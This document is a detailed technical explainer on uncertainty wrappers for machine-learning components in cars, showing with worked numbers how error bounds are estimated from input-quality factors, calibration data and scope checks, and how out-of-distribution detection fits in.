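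Conditions need to occur at realistic frequencies in the calibration data because each region still mixes different conditions. If the invented classifier has only a rain sensor, all rainy images form one region, with the error rate of 15.5% given earlier. One in five of those images is dark. A calibration set with equal numbers of daylight and dark images would give an estimated error rate of 27.5%, and the car would be far too cautious in the rain. If dark images were too rare, the estimate would be too low.

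Strictly, only the mix of inputs inside each region has to be realistic. Developers could double the number of rainy images to estimate that region's error rate more precisely, provided one in five of them was still dark. They would then have to weight the regions by their real frequencies when computing an overall error rate.

### A factor nobody measured

The nine deficits leave out several on the 2019 list, including stickers, bent signs, snow on the sign and branches in front of it. At least some of these are hard to draw. Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández note that drawing a broken sign requires deleting part of the sign and inventing a realistic background. How hard a deficit is to draw doesn't affect how dangerous it is, so a list limited to easily drawn deficits may omit serious ones. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) fills part of the gap with artificial German signs whose wear and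 faded colours imitate those of real signs.

A region's average error rate can be right even when a factor is missing. Suppose that 90 of the 9,000 clear images show signs with stickers and that the classifier gets 18 of those wrong. The region's 45 errors, and therefore its 0.5% error rate, already include those 18. But the risk is 20% for a sign with stickers and about 0.3% for the rest, and the car uses 0.5% for both. In a town where one sign in ten has stickers, the error rate in clear weather would be about 2.3%, more than four times the estimate.

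No list of quality factors can cover every unusual input. The Lamarr Institute's 2022 article *Uncertainty estimation* mentions a pedestrian in a lion costume at carnival. If the pedestrian is close to the car on a bright, dry day, every quality factor indicates an easy image. Catching such cases requires a check for unfamiliar inputs as well as measurements of rain and light.

### A sensor that misreads the weather

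In a simulation, developers know exactly how much rain they have added. A real rain sensor is less reliable, which can make the estimated error rates too low. Suppose the sensor misses 200 of 1,000 rainy images, at random, and the component is wrong on about 31 of those 200. The sensor then reports 9,200 images as dry, and the component is wrong on about 76 of them, or 0.83%. An estimate calibrated on the true weather would still be 0.5%.

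The remedy is to calibrate with the readings the car will actually have, which is the purpose of step 6 of the procedure. Jöckel and Kläs add random error to the simulated instruments, for example about 8 metres to the satellite position, so that the "dry" region gets the correct, higher rate. This works only if the simulated sensor errors resemble the real ones. A sensor that fails mostly in fine spray at night would do more harm than one that fails at random.

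A second model used in place of a sensor has the same weakness. Taylor and colleagues gave an unchanged object detector a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather, aiming to miss no more than 20% of objects on average. On the DAWN photographs, the separate thresholds missed about 19% of objects in every condition, while a single threshold missed 25% in fog. Choosing the right threshold requires identifying the weather, however, and the researchers could not isolate fog when they tried to do this from the camera alone.

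They also found that when both misses and false alarms were penalized, setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather worked no better than using a single one. They concluded that the useful information lay in the individual detections, and based their new method on the detector's own outputs and properties such as a box's size, position and overlap with other boxes. Their goal was to decide which detections to keep, so the result does not show that weather is useless for estimating risk, but it does suggest measuring the object as well as the weather.

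### Does artificial bad weather predict real errors?

In 2019, Jöckel and Kläs had not yet established what intensity of rain drawn onto an image corresponds to a given amount of rainfall, such as 4 mm. They also left comparing the effects of artificial and natural deficits for future work. If the drawn rain is too mild, every estimated probability of error for rainy images will be too low, however carefully the developers calibrate.

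The most direct evidence comes from Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They took many models that label every pixel of a street scene and compared their scores on artificially degraded images with their scores on real photographs taken in bad conditions. The correlations across models varied widely:

| Artificial deficit | Real condition | Correlation |
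|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 deficits | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial deficits are generally a reliable substitute for real ones, though not for every condition. Laying a semi-transparent picture of frost over the image predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. They used generic image effects at one fixed strength, so a method that accounts for distance might do better on fog.

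A high correlation across models helps in choosing a model, but it is not enough for an uncertainty wrapper, which needs the right error rate for the one model it surrounds. If three models had error rates of 5%, 10% and 15% in artificial fog and 20%, 40% and 60% in real fog, the correlation would be perfect, yet every estimate based on artificial fog would be a quarter of the true rate.

Other recent studies test whether the images look real. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) added fog, rain, snow and night to 40 clear photographs and had three AI models judge the results. The judges accepted images from the best generative model about 3.6 times as often as those from the best rule-based program. For most conditions, the leading generative models matched or exceeded the acceptance rate of real photographs.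 These results are much better than those of an earlier trial by Jöckel and Seifert of Fraunhofer IESE, in which GPT-4o produced acceptable rain and haze on traffic signs but mishandled darkness and backlight, and added no visible dirt or steam.

Appearance is a doubtful guide to errors, though. The artificial snow in the study by Agnihotri and colleagues looked different from real snow to a person, yet it had the highest correlation. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range found in real photographs, but explicitly does not treat this as proof that they affect models as real rain and snow do.

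There is still little direct comparison with real driving. Vassilev and colleagues drove both a real test vehicle and a simulated one and found that perception got worse as expected, but they describe this as a limited, qualitative check. Li and colleagues leave open whether their results hold in natural weather on a new route. *FogDrive* (2026) presents a set of simulated foggy scenes and advises validating any result on real measurements.

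For regions with a high error rate, that validation can be done with relatively few real images. If artificial images give a rate of 47.5% for rainy nights, 100 independent real ones should produce about 47 errors, give or take ten. Sixty-five errors would be strong evidence that the artificial rain or darkness was too mild. In the clear-weather region, a rate of 0.5% means one error in every 200 images, so developers would need thousands of real images to notice that the true rate was twice as high.

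## How are input quality and measured reliability combined into one estimate?

The uncertainty wrapper, which Kläs and Sembach presented in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019), can convert input-quality readings, such as 7 mm of rain an hour, into the probability that a car's sign classifier is wrong. Its main part is the quality impact model, usually a decision tree, which sorts inputs into regions using yes-or-no tests on the quality factors. Each region has one upper bound on the classifier's error rate there. Developers calculate these bounds from labelled cases before the car goes on the road.

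### Marking outcomes right or wrong

Developers first run the finished model on labelled cases. For each case, they record the quality factors and whether the model was right, for example "7 mm of rain, dark, 40 metres, wrong". After that, they don't need the picture or any knowledge of how the model works inside, so the procedure works for any kind of model.

How each case is marked depends on which errors matter. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that must stop at stop signs. A missed stop sign counts as a failure, but a stop sign reported where there is none does not, so the developers only need images that contain stop signs. If they later decided to count false reports too, they would have to mark the cases again and rebuild the tree.

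The tree predicts the right-or-wrong mark rather than the sign. Walraven, Adhikari and Veenman (2022) illustrate the difference in *PERFEX*, which describes a similar method from the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research. They generated 300 artificial points with two coordinates, x and y. Most points with x below 20 were red and most of the others were blue, so their classifier used only x. They then swapped the colours of some points with y above 12. A tree grown on the right-or-wrong marks split the points at y = 10.96 and did not use x. The classifier was right on all 200 points below that line and on 72% of the 100 points above it. A tree grown to predict colour would have split on x, which would not have shown where the classifier fails.

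The model's own answer can also be useful to the tree, since a classifier may be more reliable when it answers "yes" than when it answers "no". In their blood-cell study, Jöckel and colleagues recommend either adding the answer to the list of factors or building two trees, one for cells the classifier assigns to a given type and one for the rest.

### Growing the tree

Groß and colleagues built their tree with CART, a standard procedure that tries every factor and cut-off and chooses the split that makes the two resulting groups most uniform. They measured uniformity with the Gini index. For a group with error rate p, the index equals 2p(1 − p), the probability that the model is right on one and wrong on the other of two cases drawn at random from the group. It is zero if the model is always right or always wrong in that group.

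Suppose that developers grow a tree on the 10,000 images of the invented traffic-sign example, and that all 9,000 clear images show daylight. The average Gini index, weighted by group size, is:

- without a split: 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392
- after a split by rain: 0.90 × 0.0100 + 0.10 × 0.2620 = 0.0352
- after a split by light: 0.98 × 0.0212 + 0.02 × 0.4988 = 0.0308

CART therefore splits by light first, although rain affects five times as many images. It then splits the daylight images by rain, which produces the three conditions in the original table. Groß and colleagues allowed up to eight splits in a row, enough for 256 regions.

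These images include no dry nights, so CART does not split the dark images by rain. A car using this tree on a dry night would get the estimate for a rainy one. Training data that covers the conditions evenly prevents this problem.

Walraven and colleagues instead pick the split with the largest difference in accuracy between the two groups. On the invented images, this rule would also choose light. But it doesn't account for group size, so it is more likely to pick a split that produces a small group with an extreme result, which makes the minimum group size more important.

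People can read a finished tree and check whether its splits make sense, which is one reason the Fraunhofer researchers chose trees. However, the estimates jump abruptly at the split boundaries. Gerber and colleagues point out that a pedestrian at 14.9 metres and one at 15.1 metres may get quite different estimates.

### Fresh cases for the error rates

Developers should not use the error rates that come with the tree, because CART searches for boundaries that make the groups look different, and some of the differences it finds are due to chance. If ten groups of 100 images all have a true error rate of 5%, each should contain about five errors, but there is a 72% chance that at least one contains two or fewer. A procedure that searches for low-error groups will find that one and give it a rate of 2% or less. CART chooses among far more than ten groups, so the effect can be stronger. Rates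 in the worst regions tend to be too high for the same reason, but rates that are too low are more dangerous for a car.

*Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2015) introduced the terms still used for "adaptive" estimation, which uses the same data to form the regions and calculate the estimates, and "honest" estimation, which uses separate samples. In simulations in *Tree-Values* (2021), ordinary 95% intervals calculated from the same data used to form the tree contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

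Honest estimation uses each case for either search or estimation, but not both, and *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) examines when this helps and when it hurts. Statisticians have therefore looked for ways to use all the data for both purposes and then correct for the search. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, compares several of these methods with simple splitting. The theoretical guarantees for these corrections require the variance of the noise to be known. The variance of a right-or-wrong mark is p(1 − p), where p is the error rate the developers want to estimate, so the corrections do not carry over directly.

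The uncertainty wrapper uses honest estimation. Developers pass the calibration data through the finished tree and count the cases and errors in each region. *Tree-Values* warns that splitting the data gives correct intervals only for the cases held back, not for the average over both halves. This limitation doesn't matter for the wrapper, because it has to estimate the error rate on future inputs, and the calibration cases are meant to be a sample of those.

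Fresh data also correct for the model's lower error rate on its own training examples. Groß and colleagues and Jöckel and colleagues grew their trees on the training data, where the error rate in every region is likely to be too low. Böhm, Broy and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Engineering of Collaborative Embedded Systems*, call the wrapper's estimates unbiased because they do not rely on data used to train the model. In those two studies, this is true of the error rates but not of the region boundaries, which were drawn using the training data. If a network has memorised its rainy training images, it makes few errors on them, and CART may miss a split on rain that would matter for new images. Gerber and colleagues avoided this problem by using a pedestrian detector that others had trained on a different collection of images.

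### An upper bound for each region

Even on fresh data, a region can show few errors by luck. The wrapper therefore states an upper bound instead of the observed rate. Suppose a region has n calibration cases, k of them errors, and the developers choose a confidence level CL, such as 0.99. The bound is the largest p for which

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≥ 1 − CL

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is p. Statisticians call the result the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. When k is less than n, it equals the CL quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which ordinary statistics software can calculate.

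For the invented classifier, with the three conditions as regions and the same counts in the calibration data, the bounds at 99% confidence are:

| Region | Cases | Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% | 0.70% |
| Rainy | 800 | 60 | 7.5% | 9.9% |
| Rainy and dark | 200 | 95 | 47.5% | 55.9% |

If the true error rate on clear images were 0.70%, the developers would expect 63 errors, and only about one calibration set in a hundred would have 45 or fewer. So they treat rates above 0.70% as ruled out. A car with an error limit of 1% could now act on clear images, which it could not have done using the overall rate of 2%.

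The 99% means that if developers repeated the calibration many times with new data, at least 99% of the bounds for a given region would be at or above its true error rate. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares the wrapper with conformal prediction, whose guarantee applies instead to a set of possible answers.

The caution has a cost. Weighted by the number of images, the three bounds average about 2.5%, although the classifier gets only 2% wrong.

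C4.5, an earlier decision-tree method, also uses the bound as the estimate. It takes the upper binomial limit as the predicted error rate of a leaf, which is an end point of the tree and so a region (MIT CSAIL, *Confidence Level*). *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) applies the two-sided version to groups formed from the network's own confidence instead of from rain or light.

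### Looking up the estimate on the road

The car needs only the tree and its list of bounds. It reads its sensors, follows the splits to a region and attaches that region's bound to the classifier's answer. With a tree like the one Groß and colleagues describe, reaching a region takes at most eight comparisons.

In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, a Fraunhofer poster by Kläs and Jöckel, a classifier reports a 50 km/h limit in three situations. The wrapper estimates the uncertainty at below 0.2% at a location in Germany without rain, and at 1.7% at the same location in 7 mm of rain an hour. In New York the estimate is 100%, because the wrapper also adds the risk that the car has left the target application scope. All three estimates are for a confidence level of 99.99%.

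### How many cases a region needs

When a region contains no errors, the formula becomes simple. The probability of n correct outcomes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 1 − CL gives

upper bound = 1 − (1 − CL)^(1/n)

Groß and colleagues required at least 200 calibration cases in each region and used a confidence level of 99.9%. If the classifier makes no errors on 200 cases, the upper bound on its error rate is 3.4%, so their smallest regions could not have received a lower estimate, however good the classifier was there. The lowest bound they report is 0.72%, which requires at least 956 cases without an error. For some cell types, Jöckel and colleagues accepted regions with only 50 cases at 99% confidence. The lowest possible bound for such a region is 8.8%, although their classifiers' overall error rates were below 1%.

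Higher confidence requires more test cases. Demonstrating the poster's 0.2% at 99.99% confidence would require at least 4,601 faultless cases. Kläs and colleagues work through the same target with 100,000 images of stop signs and find that the classifier must miss fewer than 149 of them. Its observed error rate must therefore be below 0.15%, about a quarter less than the rate the developers want to demonstrate.

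The gap between the observed rate and the bound shrinks as a region grows. With the same observed rate of 0.5% and a confidence level of 99%:

| Cases | Errors | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.3% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 9,000 | 45 | 0.70% |
| 90,000 | 450 | 0.56% |

Increasing the number of cases from 200 to 2,000 lowers the bound by 2.3 percentage points, but adding 88,000 more lowers it by less than another half a point.

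Walraven and colleagues instead set the minimum region size by requiring the 95% confidence interval for a region's accuracy to be at most ten percentage points wide, which takes about 384 cases. An interval that wide can distinguish 72% accuracy from 100%, but it is of little use when the error rate is 0.5%. Their formula is also an approximation that gives a zero-width interval when a region has no errors. For 384 cases with no errors, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is 0.78%.

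### Small regions and large ones

Large regions give tight bounds, but they may mix cases with very different risks. If the developers of the invented classifier merged all the rainy images into one region, that region would have 155 errors in 1,000 cases and a bound of 18%. The bound would be valid for rainy images as a group, but far too low for those taken at night and nearly twice as high as necessary for those taken in daylight.

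Splitting a region can therefore be worth the loss of data. In the 200 rainy night images, the classifier misclassified 15 of the 100 near signs and 80 of the 100 far signs. As a single region, these images have a bound of 56%. Splitting them lowers the bound for near signs to 25%, even though that region has only half as many images, and raises the bound for far signs to 88%.

If the developers then divided the near signs into ten groups of ten, most of this gain would disappear, because a group with one error in ten cases has a bound of 50%.

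Groß and colleagues grew the tree first, then pruned it until every region had at least 200 calibration cases. Removing a split merges the two regions it separated. Pruning depends only on the number of cases in a region, not the number of errors, so it doesn't favour regions that happened to have few errors. A developer who instead tried several trees and kept the one whose bounds were lowest on the calibration data would bring back the problem that fresh data were supposed to solve.

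The right minimum region size depends on the component. For a warning light, an error bound of 3% may be low enough, and small regions make the estimates more specific. A car that may act only when the bound is below 1% needs larger regions, because 200 cases can't give a bound that low at 99.9% confidence, even with no errors.

### Many bounds at once

The chosen confidence level applies to each bound separately. If a tree has 256 regions and each bound has a 0.1% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 23% when the regions are independent.

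Park and colleagues solve this by dividing the permitted chance of failure by the number of groups. For all three of the invented classifier's bounds to hold together with 99% confidence, each can have only a 0.33% chance of failing. The bounds then rise from 0.70% to 0.74%, from 9.9% to 10.4% and from 55.9% to 57.3%. The correction remains practical even with many regions. For all 256 bounds to hold together with 99.9% confidence, a region with no observed errors would need 1,724 cases instead of 956 to reach a bound of 0.72%.

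Whether developers need the correction depends on how the car uses the estimates. If the car only displays them, an occasional bound that is slightly too low does little harm. It is riskier if the car acts only where the bound is below a limit. Suppose the limit is 1% and 100 regions all have a true error rate of 1.1%. At 99% confidence, on average at most about one region will get a bound below the limit by chance, and the car will act only there. The error rate there is only slightly above the limit, but the 99% confidence isn't guaranteed to hold for regions selected because their bounds are below the limit.

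### Many pictures of one sign

The binomial formula assumes that the calibration cases are independent, meaning that an error on one does not make an error on another more likely. Photographs of the same sign violate this assumption. If a sticker makes the sign hard to classify in one picture, the sign will probably be hard to classify in a picture taken a moment later.

Groß and colleagues combined a network's answers for successive pictures by multiplying their error probabilities. This is correct only when the errors are independent, and it gave estimates that were far too low. They attribute this to conditions that change slowly or not at all, which lead the network to repeat its mistakes.

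Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such clusters. If each sign appears in m pictures and the marks of two pictures of the same sign have a correlation of ρ, then n pictures are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Suppose that the 200 rainy night images show only 20 signs, ten times each, and that ρ is 0.5. They are then worth about 36 independent images, and the upper bound rises from 56% to about 67%.

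By the same arithmetic, the lowest published bounds may be too low. The 0.72% bound comes from a version of the wrapper that combines successive answers, and it applied to 65.9% of the cases. The calibration data had 392 signs, each in 28 artificial weather situations with ten pictures per situation, or 109,760 pictures. If the region held 65.9% of them, it had about 72,300 pictures, and a bound of 0.72% corresponds to roughly 450 errors. But if the ten pictures of a sign in one situation all fell into the same region and were always right or wrong together, the region would have only about 7,230 independent cases with 45 errors, and the bound would be 0.97%.

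The 28 versions of each sign are not independent, because they start from the same photographs. If each sign counted as one case, even 392 signs with no errors could not support an error bound below 1.7% at 99.9% confidence. That is too pessimistic, because the weather differs between versions. The true figure depends on how strongly the errors cluster by sign, which can't be determined from the number of pictures alone.

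The problem is worse for blood cells. Jöckel and colleagues calibrated on 2,294,156 measured cells and other particles, but these came from only 33 donors. They added up the estimates for individual cells to get a range for the share of each cell type in a blood sample. For some samples the range was too narrow and missed the true share. They suggest this may be because cells from the same sample are dependent, and say that collecting independent cells would take an unrealistic number of blood samples.

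A sample of 33 donors is too small to establish much about unusual people. Even if the classifier had worked well on all 33, developers could conclude with 99% confidence only that it fails on fewer than roughly 13% of donors. Millions more cells from the same people would not lower that 13% limit.

Groß and colleagues kept all pictures of a sign in the same dataset, but this does not make the pictures within that dataset independent. To get a realistic bound, developers can use one randomly chosen picture per sign, or repeatedly resample whole signs and see how much the error rate varies. The best remedy is to photograph more signs rather than take more pictures of each.

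### The mix of cases and their labels

The upper bound allows for bad luck in drawing the calibration cases, but not for drawing them from the wrong population. If the true error rate in rain is 15.5%, but dark images are so rare in the calibration data that the observed rate is only 9.5%, the bound is 11.9% with 1,000 cases and 9.7% with 100,000. Collecting more data of the same kind moves the bound closer to 9.5% and further from the true rate.

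Small sampling details can cause such a shift. A sign looks larger as the car gets closer, so pictures from the end of an approach are easier to recognize. Groß and colleagues took ten consecutive pictures from each series, starting at a random point, to avoid estimates biased by distance.

The binomial formula also doesn't account for wrong labels. Kläs and colleagues note that images that are hard to label are often hard to classify too, so developers cannot assume that the classifier's error rate on mislabelled images is average. They propose assuming the worst, that every wrong label hides a failure, and adding the rate of wrong labels to the bound. This has a large effect when the target is strict. In their stop-sign example, if 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the classifier must miss fewer than 64 of the 100,000 signs to meet the target, instead of fewer than 149. Checking the labels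 may then be less work than improving the classifier as a way to lower the bound.

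## What happens when an input lies outside the tested conditions?

Suppose someone ships a car with the invented sign classifier from Germany to New York and drives it on a clear, dry day. The rain sensor reads zero and the light is good, so the decision tree puts every image in the clear region and gives an upper bound of 0.70% on the probability of error. But an American speed-limit sign is a white rectangle with a number in miles per hour. The classifier can only answer with one of the German signs it has learned, so it may get nearly every speed limit wrong.

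The developers calculated the 0.70% correctly, but they used images from German roads, which provide no information about American signs. Kläs notes more generally that even a representative test set supports statistical guarantees only while the model is used within its intended scope.

### Bad weather, foreign roads and gaps in the test data

An input can be risky for several reasons, and each calls for a different response:

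| Situation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Poor input within scope | A rainy night in Germany | A region with a high bound |
| Good input out of scope | A clear day in New York | A check on the scope |
| Input within scope but missing from the test data | A German sign covered in snow, when all test images date from May to October | Better test data or a narrower scope |

Developers decide whether conditions such as dense fog belong in the scope. They can give fog its own region if they have enough foggy calibration images. With only a handful, they can exclude fog from the scope, as they would images from a foreign country.

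The snow-covered sign is the hardest of the three examples to detect. The car is in Germany as intended, so a scope check finds no problem, but no region's error rate accounts for signs like this one. Kläs attributes such gaps to biased selection of the test data and lists random, stratified and cluster sampling as ways to avoid them. Developers who cannot get winter images can instead limit the scope to May through October. The car can then at least use the date to detect when it has no valid estimate.

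### Checks on known limits

The simplest scope checks compare a sensor reading with a limit the developers specified. In the design Böhm and colleagues describe, one part of the uncertainty wrapper uses the GPS signal to determine whether the vehicle is still in Germany. Another part converts the results of all such checks into a probability that the input is out of scope.

Speed can serve the same purpose. Gerber and colleagues restricted their pedestrian detector to urban driving, and a car travelling at 130 km/h is almost certainly not on a city street. For a blood-cell classifier, an obvious factor to check would be the make of the measuring instrument.

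The date matters because conditions change after testing. According to Kläs, Germany introduced, changed or abolished more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. A classifier tested on the signs of 2016 is slightly out of date a year later, even if it is used only in Germany. This check gives a probability rather than a yes or no because the date does not show whether a particular sign is one of the new ones.

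Some limits are hard to check while the car is driving. For example, the scope of the pedestrian detector ends at 25 metres, but a car can't easily measure the distance to a pedestrian the detector has missed. Developers also can't check limits they didn't think of. For those, Kläs suggests novelty detection, which looks for inputs unlike those seen before.

### Combining the two risks

Let u be the upper bound on the error rate for the input's region, and let s be the probability that the input is out of scope. The law of total probability splits the risk of error into two cases:

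P(error) = P(error | in scope) × P(in scope) + P(error | out of scope) × P(out of scope)

The first conditional probability is at most u. Nobody knows the second, so the wrapper uses the worst possible value, which is 1. This gives

P(error) ≤ u(1 − s) + s = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − s)

Let s be an upper limit on the probability that an input is out of scope, and u an upper limit on the probability of error if it is in scope. Then (1 − u)(1 − s) is a lower limit on the probability that the input is in scope and the outcome is right. The two risks need not be independent, because u applies only to inputs within scope. But u and s must describe the same kind of input. For example, if a component is intended for use in one country and the car mostly meets fog abroad, s should be higher in fog.

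With u = 0.7% and s = 5%, the bound is 1 − 0.993 × 0.95, or about 5.7%. Other values of s give:

| Probability of being out of scope | Combined bound for u = 0.7% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% |
| 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 5.7% |
| 100% | 100% |

A car that may act only when the risk is below 1% therefore needs s to be below about 0.3%, even in clear weather. If s is 5%, a perfect classifier would lower the bound only from 5.7% to 5.0%.

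Kläs and Sembach made the same worst-case assumption in 2019, reasoning that nobody can obtain representative samples of everything outside the scope. Kläs and colleagues derived the formula again in 2022 for safety arguments.

The assumption is deliberately pessimistic. A New York stop sign is a red octagon with the word "STOP", much like a German one, so the classifier would probably recognise it. If it were right on half of the out-of-scope images, the risk in the example would be at most about 3.2% instead of 5.7%. But models can do very poorly on unfamiliar inputs. *OODBench* (2026) tests large models that process images and text. All of them did significantly worse on its hard set of unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, and several scored between 34% and 50%, where guessing would score 50%.

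The estimate of s is usually the weakest part of the calculation. Kläs and colleagues suggest basing it on records of where similar vehicles have driven and how often signs have changed, and on expert estimates, which they advise making pessimistic. In their stop-sign example, s is 0.05%. To keep the total below 0.2%, the developers must then show an error rate of at most 0.15% within scope.

They also calculate the benefit of a GPS check. They assume that driving abroad accounts for half of the out-of-scope cases and that the check detects 99% of those, so it catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases. The probability of an undetected out-of-scope case is then about 0.025%. On its own, the check would relax the requirement within scope from 0.15% to about 0.175%. It cannot detect the other half of the out-of-scope cases, such as redesigned signs on German roads.

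A 99% confidence level for u does not automatically apply to the total. If s is an expert's guess, the total is only as reliable as that guess.

### Measuring how far a batch is from the training data

SafeML, a method that Fraunhofer IESE developed with university partners, compares recent inputs with the training data to detect unfamiliar conditions. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* explains how this works for a property such as brightness. Developers plot a curve showing the share of training images below each brightness value. A car plots the same curve for its recent images, and a distance measure compares the two.

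One such measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest vertical gap between the curves. If 50% of the training images and 80% of the recent ones are darker than a certain level, the distance is at least 0.3.

This comparison does not work well for a single image. The image's curve jumps from 0 to 1 at one point, so the distance is at least 0.5 even if its brightness is exactly the median of the training data. The distance exceeds 0.95 for one in ten ordinary images. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) therefore calculated in *Keep your Distance* how many inputs a reliable comparison needs. For data from a driving simulator, it needed 120.

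A distance is not yet a probability. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) tried to convert one into the other:

1. They trained a network on German traffic signs, on which it reached 99.6% accuracy.
2. They added artificial fog and frost to separate test images.
3. They assembled batches of 50 images with different shares of misclassified images, so that the batches covered the whole range of accuracy.
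4. They measured each batch's distance from the training data, using 11 summary features taken from the network instead of the raw pixels.
5. They fitted a curve that gives the expected share of errors for each distance.

They then applied the curve to new batches and rejected those with an estimated error rate above 50%. For the Cramér–von Mises distance, which adds up the squared gaps between two curves, the results were:

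| Defects in the new images | Bad batches rejected | Bad batches missed | Good batches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost, as in calibration | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Frost and snow | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Motion blur and poor focus | 8 | 0 | 7 |

A bad batch is one in which the network actually got more than half of the images wrong. The method caught most of these, including all eight with unfamiliar kinds of blur, but nearly half of the rejected batches with such blur were good. With so few bad batches, the differences between the rows may be due to chance. In a comparison that used a 40% limit on the estimated error rate, the curve caught 109 bad batches and missed 23, whereas an older fixed threshold for the same distance caught none.

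Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* repeats the procedure with a different network and 1,500 calibration batches, again of 50 images each. Ten batches of traffic signs received estimates between 0 and 0.11, and ten batches of photographed house numbers received 0.88 to 1.00. In a second demonstration, with a person detector, familiar images received 0.01 to 0.15 and street scenes from another collection received about 0.44. Fraunhofer IESE does not report how well the detector found people in those street scenes, so readers cannot tell whether 0.44 was a good estimate of its error rate.

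### Why the batch estimate does not fit a single sign

The estimate describes 50 images together, but a car has to decide about the sign in front of it. One out-of-scope image in a batch of 50 can move the batch's curve by at most two percentage points, so the distance hardly changes. The reverse error is also likely, because 50 consecutive pictures of one ordinary stop sign differ from a training set with 43 kinds of sign, and the car might reject them for that reason alone.

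Farhad and colleagues acknowledge that they compute distances for each feature separately and then average them, which can miss unusual combinations. For example, if red signs in the training data always have a white border and blue signs never do, a blue sign with a white border is a new combination of familiar features. Farhad and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to other data. *Q-SafeML* (2025) notes that the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 cites SafeML, but that choosing the threshold remains a challenge.

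Using this estimate as s in the combined formula, as Farhad and colleagues envisage, would also count some errors twice. The fitted curve predicts the share of wrong outcomes, whereas s should be the probability of being out of scope. Fog on a German road is within scope, and the bound u for a foggy region already includes the errors that fog causes. If the classifier gets 20% of foggy images wrong and the curve predicts this correctly, the formula gives 36% with u and s both at 20%. That is still a valid upper bound, but it is needlessly high.

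### Can a detector recognise one unfamiliar image?

Other methods do give a score to each image. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, arrived independently at the same product as the uncertainty wrapper:

P(correct) ≥ P(correct | familiar) × P(familiar)

The method estimates the second factor with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learns from the training images, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. In the test, a robot drove across a simulated moon and met astronauts and equipment absent from its training data. The product of the two factors was close to 1 for nearly all correctly classified images and below 0.3 for most images with unfamiliar objects. The results are impressive, but they come from one simulated landscape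 with a few kinds of unfamiliar object. The method also takes the first factor from the classifier's own probabilities, which may be wrong.

Results on large collections of photographs are much less encouraging. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 image classifiers with detectors that treat an uncertain answer as a sign of an unfamiliar image. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

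Li and colleagues argue that such failures are inherent in the approach, because a network can learn to tell cats from trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs, a detector based on the network's internal features scored 0.537, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detection improved only slowly with larger models and more training data. By the same reasoning, a classifier trained only on German signs did not need to learn what distinguishes them from other countries' signs.

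Adding an "anything else" category to the classifier worked only when the new images resembled the examples in that category. Developers could therefore prepare a car for American signs by collecting examples of them, but only if they knew in advance that such signs could be a problem.

Newer detectors still often accept unfamiliar images that are similar to familiar ones. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that matches pictures with words to compare each image with the names of 1,000 familiar categories and a long list of other words. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 17% of very different images and 65% of similar ones. An American traffic sign probably belongs with the similar ones.

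Those figures show how much such a detector could lower s. Suppose 500 of 10,000 images are out of scope but similar to the familiar ones. The detector accepts 9,025 of the 9,500 familiar images and about 327 of the 500 out-of-scope images, so 3.5% of the accepted images are still out of scope. If u = 0.7% also holds for the accepted images, the combined bound falls only from 5.7% to 4.2%. If the 500 images were very different from the familiar ones, the bound would fall to 1.6%.

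Even this calculation assumes that the out-of-scope images on the road resemble those in the benchmark. Kläs and colleagues point out that developers have a representative sample only from inside the scope, so they can measure how often a detector raises a false alarm but not how often it would catch out-of-scope images. The researchers recommend these detectors as a last line of defence and consider it questionable to use them in a numerical safety argument. A GPS check is different, because developers can estimate from driving records how often cars cross the border.

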